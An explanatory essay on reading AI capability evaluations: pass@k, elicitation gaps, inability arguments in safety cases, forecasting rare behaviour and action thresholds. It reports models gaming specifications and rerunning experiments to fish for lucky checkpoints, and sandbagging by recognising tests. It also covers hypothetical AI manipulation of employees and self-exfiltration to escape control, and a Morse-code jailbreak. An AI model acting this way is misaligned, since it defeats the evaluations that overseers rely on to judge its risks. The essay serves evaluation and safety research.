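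Some critics were more careful than the dictum's defenders acknowledged. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) examined a claim that GPT-3 could tell sensible questions from nonsense if the prompt told it to answer nonsense with "yo be real". He suspected that it was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. To help the model, he let it answer "I don't know" and added three worked examples. It still dismissed as nonsense a meaningful question about whether there were any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, and it answered "I don't know" when he asked whether Homer had quoted the Gettysburg Address. Davis published every question he had tried with that prompt, including the model's successes, and concluded that it did better than chance but was not reliable. He made clear that this result applied only to that prompt.

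Gwern was right about most of the reported failures. In each case, someone had asked a question once, in one format, and received a wrong answer. Nobody knew how likely a capable model was to pass such a test, so they couldn't tell how strongly a failure suggested that the model lacked the ability.

His dictum is less reliable about successes. One user asked GPT-3 how many cookies are on four plates with two cookies each, and needed about 20 tries to get the answer 8. A model that couldn't do arithmetic but picked small numbers at random, with a one in ten chance of picking 8, would produce 8 at least once in 20 tries 88% of the time. A success proves knowledge only if chance would rarely produce it in the number of attempts made.

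Repeated failures can be strong evidence that a model lacks a capability, although they cannot establish this with certainty. Suppose a model with the capability would succeed on 10% of attempts when nothing blocks it, and testers record 50 failures in a row. If they set up the test hastily, and there is a 50% chance that some fault blocks every run, the 50 failures are only about twice as likely from a model without the capability as from a model with it. If they have read the transcripts, fixed the bugs and trained away the refusals, so that the chance of such a fault is 5%, the failures are about 18 times as likely from a model without the capability.

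Finding one prompt that works isn't enough to show that a system has an ability, because a prompt that contains the answer always works, and the knowledge is then the prompt writer's. The testers have to say in advance which prompts, tools and training would count, just as the woman had to state her conditions before the draw. METR's guidelines do this roughly, by aiming for the performance that a moderate amount of further effort could reach.

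### At least one success in k attempts

An attacker who wants to get into a network can try again after a failure, so one success may be enough. Testers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts "pass@k". If the attempts are independent and each has a probability p of succeeding,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Attempts (k) | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
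| 10 | 9.6% | 40% | 89% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | practically 100% |

A model that succeeds at the hacking task 5% of the time would fail ten runs in a row about 60% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence against such a success rate. Yet an attacker who made 100 attempts with that model would almost certainly get in.

The formula can also overestimate how much repeated attempts help. Suppose a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts across a benchmark of 100 tasks. If its chance is 5% on every task, 50 attempts at each would solve about 92 of them. The same average would result if its chance were 10% on half the tasks and zero on the others, but then 50 attempts at each would solve only about 50 tasks, and no number of further attempts would solve the rest.

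Repeated attempts may also fail in the same way. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Two models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, settled on shortening the training schedule in every run, and got most of their gains from that rather than from new ideas. Another ten runs would probably have gone the same way.

One success in 100 attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. A burglar trying to open a door can tell, because the door opens. A novice who asks for help with difficult chemistry and gets one right answer and 99 wrong ones may be no better off, because they may not be able to tell which answer is right.

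#### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

People who rely on a system need to know the chance that it is right every time, rather than pass@k, the chance that it is right at least once in k tries. If a model has an independent 97% chance of answering an easy question correctly on each try, it will answer that question correctly five times in a row only about 86% of the time.

The errors might instead all fall on the same questions. A model that always answers the same 97 of 100 questions correctly and always misses the other three has the same score on a single try, but it answers 97% of the questions correctly five times in a row. Its failures come from a specific weakness, not chance. Testers can tell the two models apart only by asking each question more than once.

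For dangerous capabilities, a model's best performance usually matters more than its consistency. A model that can break into a hospital's network on most days is dangerous, even though the same success rate would make it too unreliable for reading the hospital's charts.

### How much elicitation changes a score

Two teams have each retested a model and changed only the test conditions. The GPT-4 results below come from an experiment by METR (2024), and the Claude results from *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, which the benchmark's creators posted in December 2025.

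| Model and test | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 195 tasks for agents | 5% | 30% | OpenAI's further training |
| GPT-4, same tasks | 30% | 38% | METR's prompts, tools and extra computing |
| Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench | 42% | 78% | A different scaffold |
| Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench | 78% | 95% | Corrected grading |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, CORE-Bench | 44% | 62% | A different scaffold |

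METR compared the gains from elicitation with the gains from a newer model. OpenAI's further training, which turned raw GPT-4 into a model that follows instructions, raised its score by about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent. METR's own improvements then added 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Elicitation and model version therefore made about equal differences in this experiment, although *Frontier Lag* cites METR for the claim that elicitation makes a much larger one. The experiment may even overstate the gain from elicitation, because METR had spent only a day or two looking for prompts that would get the best performance from the raw model.

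CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Its creators used one standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, to compare models fairly. The researcher Nicholas Carlini later told them that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for its own models. But the older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, so neither scaffold was better for every model. The creators suspect that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

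The grading errors are more worrying for anyone who relies on null results. When the creators built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20%, and nobody noticed that the grading was too strict, because a grading error looks just like a difficult task when most agents fail. The errors became apparent when a capable agent solved tasks by valid methods that the grading did not allow for. The creators corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed a ninth that had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online.

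Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied results from the leaderboard that includes CORE-Bench and found that, in some cases, the choice of scaffold matters nearly as much as the choice of model.

Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the CORE-Agent scaffold, and switching to Claude Code nearly doubled its score. An observer who had seen only the first result could easily have taken it for the model's limit. Still, a scaffold adapted to a model may do part of the task for it, much as the sister's face might have helped the woman with the cards. The Claude Code score is the better guide to what the model can do with suitable software, while the CORE-Agent score allows a fairer comparison with other models.

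Human standards can rest on occasional success too. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games that players must work out without instructions. According to *VISTA* (2026), the benchmark's organisers recruited 486 members of the public and gave each game to ten people who had never played it. They kept a game if at least two people finished every level, so up to eight in ten may have failed a game that is classed as solvable by humans. The scores compare the number of actions a player takes with the number that successful first-time players took, so a model may also lose points for finishing a game in more actions.

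#### What published failures leave out

Readers of research papers often can't tell how hard the researchers tried to get a model to succeed. *Frontier Lag* audited 18,574 evaluations of language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. It scored the models on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, which is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

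That median depends partly on guesses about test dates, since most papers don't report them. The median gap was only 3.52 points among 746 papers that reported dates and whose models had a score on the index. The missing details may matter more than the lag. Many recent models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off, but only 21% of the full papers on such models disclosed which setting the researchers used. Slightly over half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models in the study.

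*Frontier Lag* also points out that small losses compound. If nine features of a setup, such as the tools and the reasoning mode, each preserve 95% of what a model could do, together they preserve 63%. At 90% each, they preserve 39%. These figures assume the losses are independent, but in practice a strength in one feature can make up for a weakness in another. The audit did not rerun any tests, so it doesn't establish how many published failures a better model or setup would have reversed.

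### Failures that survive more effort

Better elicitation may not eliminate every failure. In February 2026 a METR researcher checked whether METR was underestimating models by using its own plain scaffolds. The researcher ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, on METR's software tasks, then looked for faults in the runs and rescored answers that the software had wrongly rejected.

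METR found no significant benefit from using Claude Code or Codex instead of its own scaffolds. When the results were resampled many times, Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's other scaffold in 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 to 32 million barely changed its time horizon.

On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent and 78% with the same product. The two results are compatible if METR's plain scaffold already suited Opus 4.5 and CORE-Agent did not. The size of the elicitation gap on one test therefore doesn't show how large it is on another. On METR's tasks, the check makes it less likely that a poor scaffold kept the model from showing an ability it had, so the remaining failures are stronger evidence that the ability is absent.

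AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* introduces two case studies in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the agents had six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and a virtual machine. They completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors scored their work 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

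Kirgis and colleagues traced the failures to causes such as poor judgement about what is worth publishing, drift away from the instructions, and unimaginative responses when a research design went wrong. Hardly any of these failures would be spurious by METR's definition, because adding one line to the prompt wouldn't give an agent good judgement. They are therefore more informative than a crash or a refusal would be, but there were only two projects. An agent that could never produce publishable work would be 4 times as likely to fail at both as one that could do so half the time, but only 1.2 times as likely as one that could do so one time in ten. If the agent's success rate were that low, "can't yet" would be much too strong a conclusion. The original authors may also have judged the work more harshly than an ordinary reviewer would, because they had already found their own answers.

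#### Can a model invent a training method?

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, Owen and Bye asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way of training language models. The human standard was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 hours on the specialised chips that run such experiments.

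On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement that SDPO gives. It also slowed training, and when Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable's method gave no improvement.

Both models spent part of their budget rerunning nearly identical experiments so that luck would make a useless method look better, when they could have tested other ideas. This adds weight to the result, because the easiest excuse for a failed research project is a lack of time or money. Sol's score of 15% also makes it hard to call its attempt a near miss.

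But the 3,000 hours of computing were not independent attempts, because a model that commits early to a poor idea may spend most of its budget on it, like the examiner who draws all ten cards on an off day. For each model, the evidence is closer to one failed project than to a long series of failures. One failure is about twice as likely from a model that can never match such a paper as from one that can do so half the time, but only about 1.1 times as likely as from one that can do so once in ten tries.

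It is also unclear how much of the failure was spurious. Fable described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Owen and Bye can't say whether such behaviour reflects cheating, confusion or incoherence. If a clearer instruction or a little training would have stopped it, the models might have done better research with the same ability. If the models did it because they had no better ideas, it was a result of the inability the test was meant to detect.

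Owen and Bye then did something close to an open run, in which the claimant already knows the answer. The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any model. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several discouraging experiments. Owen and Bye also gave the text of the paper to a third model, Fable 5. None of the three matched the original result.

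An examiner learns less from a blind run if the claimant has also failed the open one. Suppose a model could think of a method as good as SDPO in half of all projects, but could get such a method working within the budget only one time in five. It would then succeed in 10% of projects, and a failure would be only 1.1 to 1 evidence that it lacked this inventiveness. The test is much better evidence about whether a model can carry a project from idea to result, as Owen and Bye themselves conclude. That is the ability that matters for automating research. To rule out a fault in the setup, someone could ask human researchers to reproduce SDPO with the same starting code and budget.

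*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* credits Fable with innovations on a narrower task, a contest to train an image classifier quickly, where Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had found mostly marginal improvements. The goal was to reduce a single number, the training time, which the testers measured by running each solution 200 times. Fable's failure to match SDPO is therefore poor evidence that it can't innovate at all, and better evidence that it can't yet do so in a long project where it has to judge for itself whether an idea is working.

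## What a null result on a dangerous capability can justify

A developer whose model has failed every hacking test may want to conclude that the model is safe to release. That reasoning is an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe in some respect because tests show it can't do the dangerous thing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one as part of a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. The sketch starts from the claim that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried, divides this into claims about particular capabilities, and supports each with test results. The paper includes a disclaimer that such a case might be neither sufficient nor sound.

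### The argument step by step

Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, worked out an inability argument for one danger. They imagine an AI system that works inside the company that built it and pursues goals the company doesn't share. It might deceive, bribe or blackmail employees into helping it escape the company's control. The argument that it couldn't do so runs roughly as follows:

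1. To escape by this route, the system would have to manipulate employees successfully.
2. The tests resemble the situations it would face in the company.
3. The system did its best in the tests.
4. Its success rate on every task was below a limit chosen beforehand.
5. Therefore it couldn't manipulate employees successfully if it tried.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) makes a similar argument about hacking. It starts with ways a model could help cause harm, derives test tasks that stand in for them, specifies the test conditions, and connects those conditions to the results.

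Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, as an example of a limit, 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Meeting this limit would take 4,603 attempts per task if the model never succeeded, and about 6,600 on any task where it succeeded once. Realistic tests of manipulation require human participants, so few companies are likely to run that many.

Even a test that large would establish only the success rate under the test conditions. The detection probability d, the chance that the tests would reveal the capability if the model had it, also depends on whether the tests were realistic and whether the model did its best. Suppose an evaluator is 80% sure of each, independently, and the tests are useless unless both are true. Then d can't exceed 64%, and the evidence against the capability is at most 2.8 to 1, however many times the model fails. If the evaluator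 were 95% sure of each, the maximum would be about 10 to 1.

### Evidence for a value of d

Companies usually train their models not to manipulate people, so Dassanayake and colleagues recommend testing a version without that training, or training the model further to make a real attempt. An evaluator who does either still needs some evidence that it worked.

The most direct evidence about d comes from models with planted abilities, such as the password-locked models METR suggests using. Suppose evaluators test 20 such models and their procedure reveals the hidden ability in 18. Their best estimate of d is 90%, so a null result would favor absence by 10 to 1. But with only 20 models, d could plausibly be as low as 72%, which would reduce those odds to about 3.5 to 1. The true figure may be lower still if planted abilities are easier to recover than ones that developed during ordinary training.

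A second team can help if it works differently from the first. If each team has an 80% chance of revealing a real capability, one null result is 5 times as likely when the capability is absent as when it is present. Two null results are 25 times as likely, provided the teams' mistakes are independent. If both teams use the same software and overlook the same approach, the second result may add almost nothing to the first.

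Evaluators can also raise the computing budget and see whether the score changes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that a higher budget changes how capable an AI agent appears. If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, it may have failed only because the budget was too small. If a tenfold increase makes no difference, a larger budget probably wouldn't have helped, although a better scaffold still might.

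Finally, evaluators can separately test the abilities that a task may require. For manipulation, Dassanayake and colleagues propose three: understanding one's own situation, planning over many steps, and working out what other people think and want. A model that lacks one of them will probably fail at the whole task. They consider such a failure weaker evidence than a direct test, because the inference assumes that manipulation always requires all three. A model that plans badly but understands people well might still manipulate someone in a short conversation.

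Partial successes can show how close a model came. AISI reported that in "The Last Ones", its simulated network attack with 32 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts, so its ability was intermittent. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, testers who run it only three times have about a one in three chance of seeing no successes.

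When two models have the same null result, other evidence can also make it more likely that one of them has the ability. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of the "Elite" challenges, the hardest level in a set of hacking tasks on real software and hardware. But Sol succeeded 17% of the time on the "Hard" challenges one level below, and Astra succeeded 39% of the time. An evaluator should therefore be less confident that Astra lacks the ability to solve an Elite challenge than that Sol does. The levels are only a rough guide to difficulty, though, since Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones.

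### A million uses

Suppose the tests were realistic, the model performed as well as it could, and it failed 1,000 times out of 1,000. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 0.3%. But people may use an AI system a million times in a day, so an ability too rare to appear in the tests could still appear in use.

| Failures without a success | 95% upper limit per attempt | Occurrences expected in a million uses at that limit |
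|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column gives the largest number of occurrences that is plausible given the test results, but the true number may be zero. The calculation also assumes that each use of the model resembles an attempt in the test. Most people never ask it to break into a network, while a criminal who does may try much harder than the testers did.

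#### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only successes and failures discards useful information. Two prompts may both fail to produce a dangerous answer even though one had a 1 in 100 chance of producing it and the other had a 1 in a billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these chances to forecast behaviour that has not yet appeared.

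They begin with a sample of prompts, say 1,000, and measure each one's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. For some behaviours they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the behaviour to occur. They then take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and see how quickly the highest values rise as the sample grows. If p is a prompt's elicitation probability, they convert it to a score:

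score = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, suggests that at the top of the range this score should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The line is fitted and then extended to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose the best prompt in 100 has a 1 in a million chance of producing the behaviour, and the best in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The probability has risen from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the size of the exponent has shrunk by a third. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, which gives a forecast of about 1 in 460 for the best prompt in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the best in 100,000. A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen nothing.

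Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, mostly by forecasting whether prompts would draw out instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates matter most because they would lead a developer to think a model is safer than it is.

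A forecast within a factor of ten is useful when the alternative is an upper limit that may be thousands of times too high. But the method relies on ten prompts from one sample and assumes later prompts will be of the same kind. Jones and colleagues didn't test it against attackers who learn from their failures. They also checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the sample size, far short of the billions of requests a popular model receives.

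#### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Rare behaviour can also come from a single prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

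An automated judge classified the answers as harmful or harmless, and at this scale even a very accurate judge can produce misleading results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. The judge's errors are unlikely to explain most of Llama's 74%, because the same judge flagged so much less from Olmo. But anyone who searches for very rare successes needs a judge whose false-pass probability f is lower than the success rate they hope to detect.

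Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and the original model was a thousandth as likely to write each of them. The estimate for the original is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Their estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording doesn't show that another is safe.

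*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often each of 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing. The estimates varied substantially with the mixture of prompts as well as the model. A developer therefore can't state a model's failure rate without stating how people will use the model.

#### Simulating real use

To deal with this problem, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used real conversations that users had held with an earlier model (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They removed identifying information, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour in these replies. They then compared the counts with what happened after release.

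Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the true rate. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that had appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might remove.

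For GPT-5.4, assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would remain as common as it had been in the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation. But the simulation beat this cruder forecast on eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. The simulation is less help with behaviour so rare that it doesn't occur in the simulated results. For that behaviour, a developer has only an upper limit on its rate or a forecast from near misses.

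### How long a null result lasts

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test so far, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong defences and no route that the designers deliberately left open. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, while both Astra models did in every completed run.

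*OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed attempts. An unrelated computer fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, which AISI rightly didn't count as a failure. If Sol, which never succeeded, also had 12 attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 22%. A model that could break in once in 20 attempts would fail 12 times in a row more than half the time, so 12 failures don't show that a model can't break in.

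The test conditions made the network easier to break into. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that no person or AI system was watching for intruders, one of the usual Windows protections was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. Sol's failure under these conditions is therefore stronger evidence of inability, while Astra's successes are weaker evidence that it could break into a well-defended company.

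Other conditions weaken the evidence from Sol's failure. AISI notes that better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance could improve a model's results. The simulated network was also small, with no real users or forgotten old systems. Real companies have both, so a model that can't break into Zero Energy might find an easier way into a real company. AISI had switched off the Astra models' safeguards, so the results measure the models' abilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

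#### Overturned or overtaken

The Astra results don't show that AISI was wrong about Sol. All three models faced the same network, so the most natural explanation for a newer model succeeding where Sol failed is that the Astra models are better at hacking.

A test by Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, had a different outcome. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that only Claude Mythos finished breaking into a live network. A cheap "harness", the software around a model, then closed the gap between Mythos and the others. With this better elicitation, models that had seemed unable to do the task could do it.

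If a model that failed a test later passes under different elicitation, d was lower than the testers thought. They should also doubt every other null result from the same setup, including those for models they haven't retested. If a newer model passes where an older one failed, d may have been as high as the testers thought, and the old result still applies to the old model. Testers can distinguish these cases by running the old model again under the new conditions. Without Sol's failures for comparison, an observer couldn't have told whether Astra was more capable than its predecessor or AISI had built an easy test.

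The two cases are equally serious for someone who wants to know whether AI systems in general can break into such a network, because the answer has changed either way. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected its test to hold "for a lot longer". METR was testing Sol as recently as June, so a null result on one of the leading models was a poor guide to what its successors could do within half a year.

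A null result on the best available model suggests that weaker models lack the capability too, but they may soon catch up. In July, AISI estimated that leading open models, which anyone can download and modify, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI cautioned that the estimate did not predict whether open models would match the more recent advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

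A null result may soon stop applying even to the model that was tested, because users can give that model new tools, a better scaffold or further training after release. Dassanayake and colleagues therefore recommend setting the pass marks low enough to leave a margin for later improvements. The developer should also state in the safety case when it will repeat the tests.

### A system that recognises the test

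All these calculations become less reliable if a model can recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call "sandbagging". A model might do this to avoid restrictions or further training that would follow from a high score.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability and will show it when tested, a 5% chance that it has the capability and will conceal it, and a 75% chance that it lacks the capability. The tests would reveal an unconcealed capability 95% of the time, and in this case they do not reveal one.

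| | Before the test | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Capability the model would show | 20% | 1.2% |
| Capability the model would conceal | 5% | 6.2% |
| No capability | 75% | 92.6% |

The total probability of a dangerous capability has fallen from 25% to 7.4%, and five sixths of the remaining probability comes from possible concealment. More tests of the same kind can't bring the total below 6.25%.

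This argument has the same form as the defence of a psychic whose ability never works under test, but the priors differ. Nobody has independent evidence that psychic abilities avoid observation, and the idea mostly arose to explain failed tests. By contrast, Dassanayake and colleagues cite research in which models recognised that they were being tested, and other cases in which models deliberately underperformed. An evaluator can give a tiny prior probability to a psychic ability that evades tests, but it would be reckless to do the same for concealment by a capable model. If the evaluator had put concealment at 0.1% and no capability at 79.9%, the same failure would have left a total probability of only 1.4% that the model had the capability.

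Independent evidence can also lower the probability of concealment. Researchers can build models that hide a known ability and measure how often a check detects it. AISI tried ten detection methods this way in 2025. Suppose a check catches concealment 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the total in the example falls from 7.4% to 2.6%. But models built to hide an ability may do so less skilfully than a model that learned to by itself, and Dassanayake and colleagues warn that nobody can yet offer complete assurance.

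Concealment is an especially serious problem for tests of manipulation, because deceiving an evaluator is itself a form of manipulation. A more skilled model may be better at failing convincingly, so d could be lowest for the models that evaluators most need to catch.

Simulated use avoids part of the problem. Williams and colleagues found that models took simulated conversations for tests about as rarely as real ones, and much less often than traditional evaluations. This makes the method good for measuring misbehaviour in everyday use, but it reveals less about hacking or other abilities that everyday conversations seldom require.

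### When to act as if the capability were present

After the woman got ten cards wrong, the observer who allowed for an evasive ability still gave her a 1.4% chance of having some ability. Suppose an evaluator gives a model the same 1.4% chance of being able to cause serious damage. Should both act as if the ability were absent?

Another day of card tests would cost the examiner $1,000, and discovering a real ability would be worth $20,000 to him. There is a 1.4% chance that she has the ability, so even if another day were certain to reveal it, the expected gain would be $280, and he should send her home. If he is wrong, he loses an interesting discovery.

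The model's developer could add safeguards before release for $10 million. If the model has the capability and the developer releases it without them, the damage will be $2 billion. At a 1.4% probability that the model has the capability, the expected damage is $28 million, so the developer should pay for the safeguards even though the model is very probably harmless.

In general, let p be the probability of the capability, L the loss from wrongly clearing the model, and C the cost of the precaution. If the precaution would prevent the whole loss, it is worth taking when

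p × L > C, or p > C/L

The developer's threshold is therefore 0.5%. The examiner's threshold, the cost of another day divided by the value of a discovery, is 5%. If the safeguards would prevent only half the damage, the developer's threshold doubles to 1%, still below 1.4%.

The threshold also determines how good a test has to be. The next table assumes a prior probability of 20%, no chance of passing by luck, and no concealment beyond what d already allows for.

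| Threshold for action | Strength of null result needed | d needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 to 1 | 79% |
| 0.5% | 50 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.01% | 2,500 to 1 | 99.96% |

A test that would justify dismissing a card-namer may therefore be far too weak to justify clearing a model. The real harms from a wrong decision are much harder to estimate than these invented ones, and precautions can do harm too, for instance by keeping a model from people who would use it to repair insecure software. But the developer has to choose some threshold, even if only implicitly, and it is better to argue over explicit estimates of harm than over whether the tests "proved" anything.

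In August 2026, OpenAI increased its testing of safeguards and security before it had proof that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's safety rules define that level to include finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company said Astra's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule this level out. OODA Loop reported that OpenAI concluded the following month that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra's failure on Irregular's Elite challenges was compatible with that conclusion, because a model can be dangerous without solving the hardest problems it is given.

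### Whether any null result could be enough

Developers may complain that this reasoning makes it impossible to clear a model, because the upper limit on its success rate never reaches zero and a critic can always ask for one more scaffold, a larger budget or another search for concealment. If no result could satisfy the critics, developers would have little reason to run the tests, and showing that a model lacks an ability would be as hard as refuting a psychic's claim.

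The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities that grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, warns that today's tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out" any particular dangerous ability or kind of misbehaviour. One of its examples is a system that gave instructions for building bombs when asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. The system did this nearly every time, but the testers hadn't tried Morse code, so a million more attempts in plain English would not have revealed the behaviour.

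A developer doesn't have to rule out a capability to make a reasonable decision. The probability of the capability only has to fall below the threshold for action. A developer and its critics can agree on a stopping rule before the tests begin. The rule would name the capability, the prompts, tools and training that the testers may use, the number of attempts, the evidence required for d, and the score at which the developer must add safeguards. It would also set a date for repeating the tests. A critic who accepted the rule can't demand more testing merely because the model failed, just as a believer who approved a card test in advance can't easily reject it afterwards.

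A stopping rule restrains developers too. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, a series of 100 attempts has a 37% chance of containing no successes. A developer who can find a reason to discard any series that contains a success and start again has a 90% chance of getting at least one series without successes in five. The rule therefore has to list in advance the faults that justify a rerun, and the developer has to report every series.

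Parts of this already exist. Before examining the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more. This made clear what would count as a failure, and that the prediction allowed for up to about 30 cases in a million. AISI has released a tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops once the estimates are precise enough. But an estimate can be precise even when d is low. For example, a tool like this would stop early on a model that failed consistently because its browser was broken.

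Agreeing on a rule doesn't make a weak test more informative. If someone later discovers a fault that blocked every attempt, or a prompt like the one in Morse code, the developer has to reconsider the result regardless of the rule. For the most serious dangers, the threshold may be lower than any practical test can reach. Dassanayake and colleagues mention a possible target of no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model will copy itself out of the company. Even if tests had shown that the model would succeed in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts, the company could meet that target only if it expected no more than one attempt every 1,000 years. It would need other reasons to believe that attempts will be that rare, or controls that would stop them.
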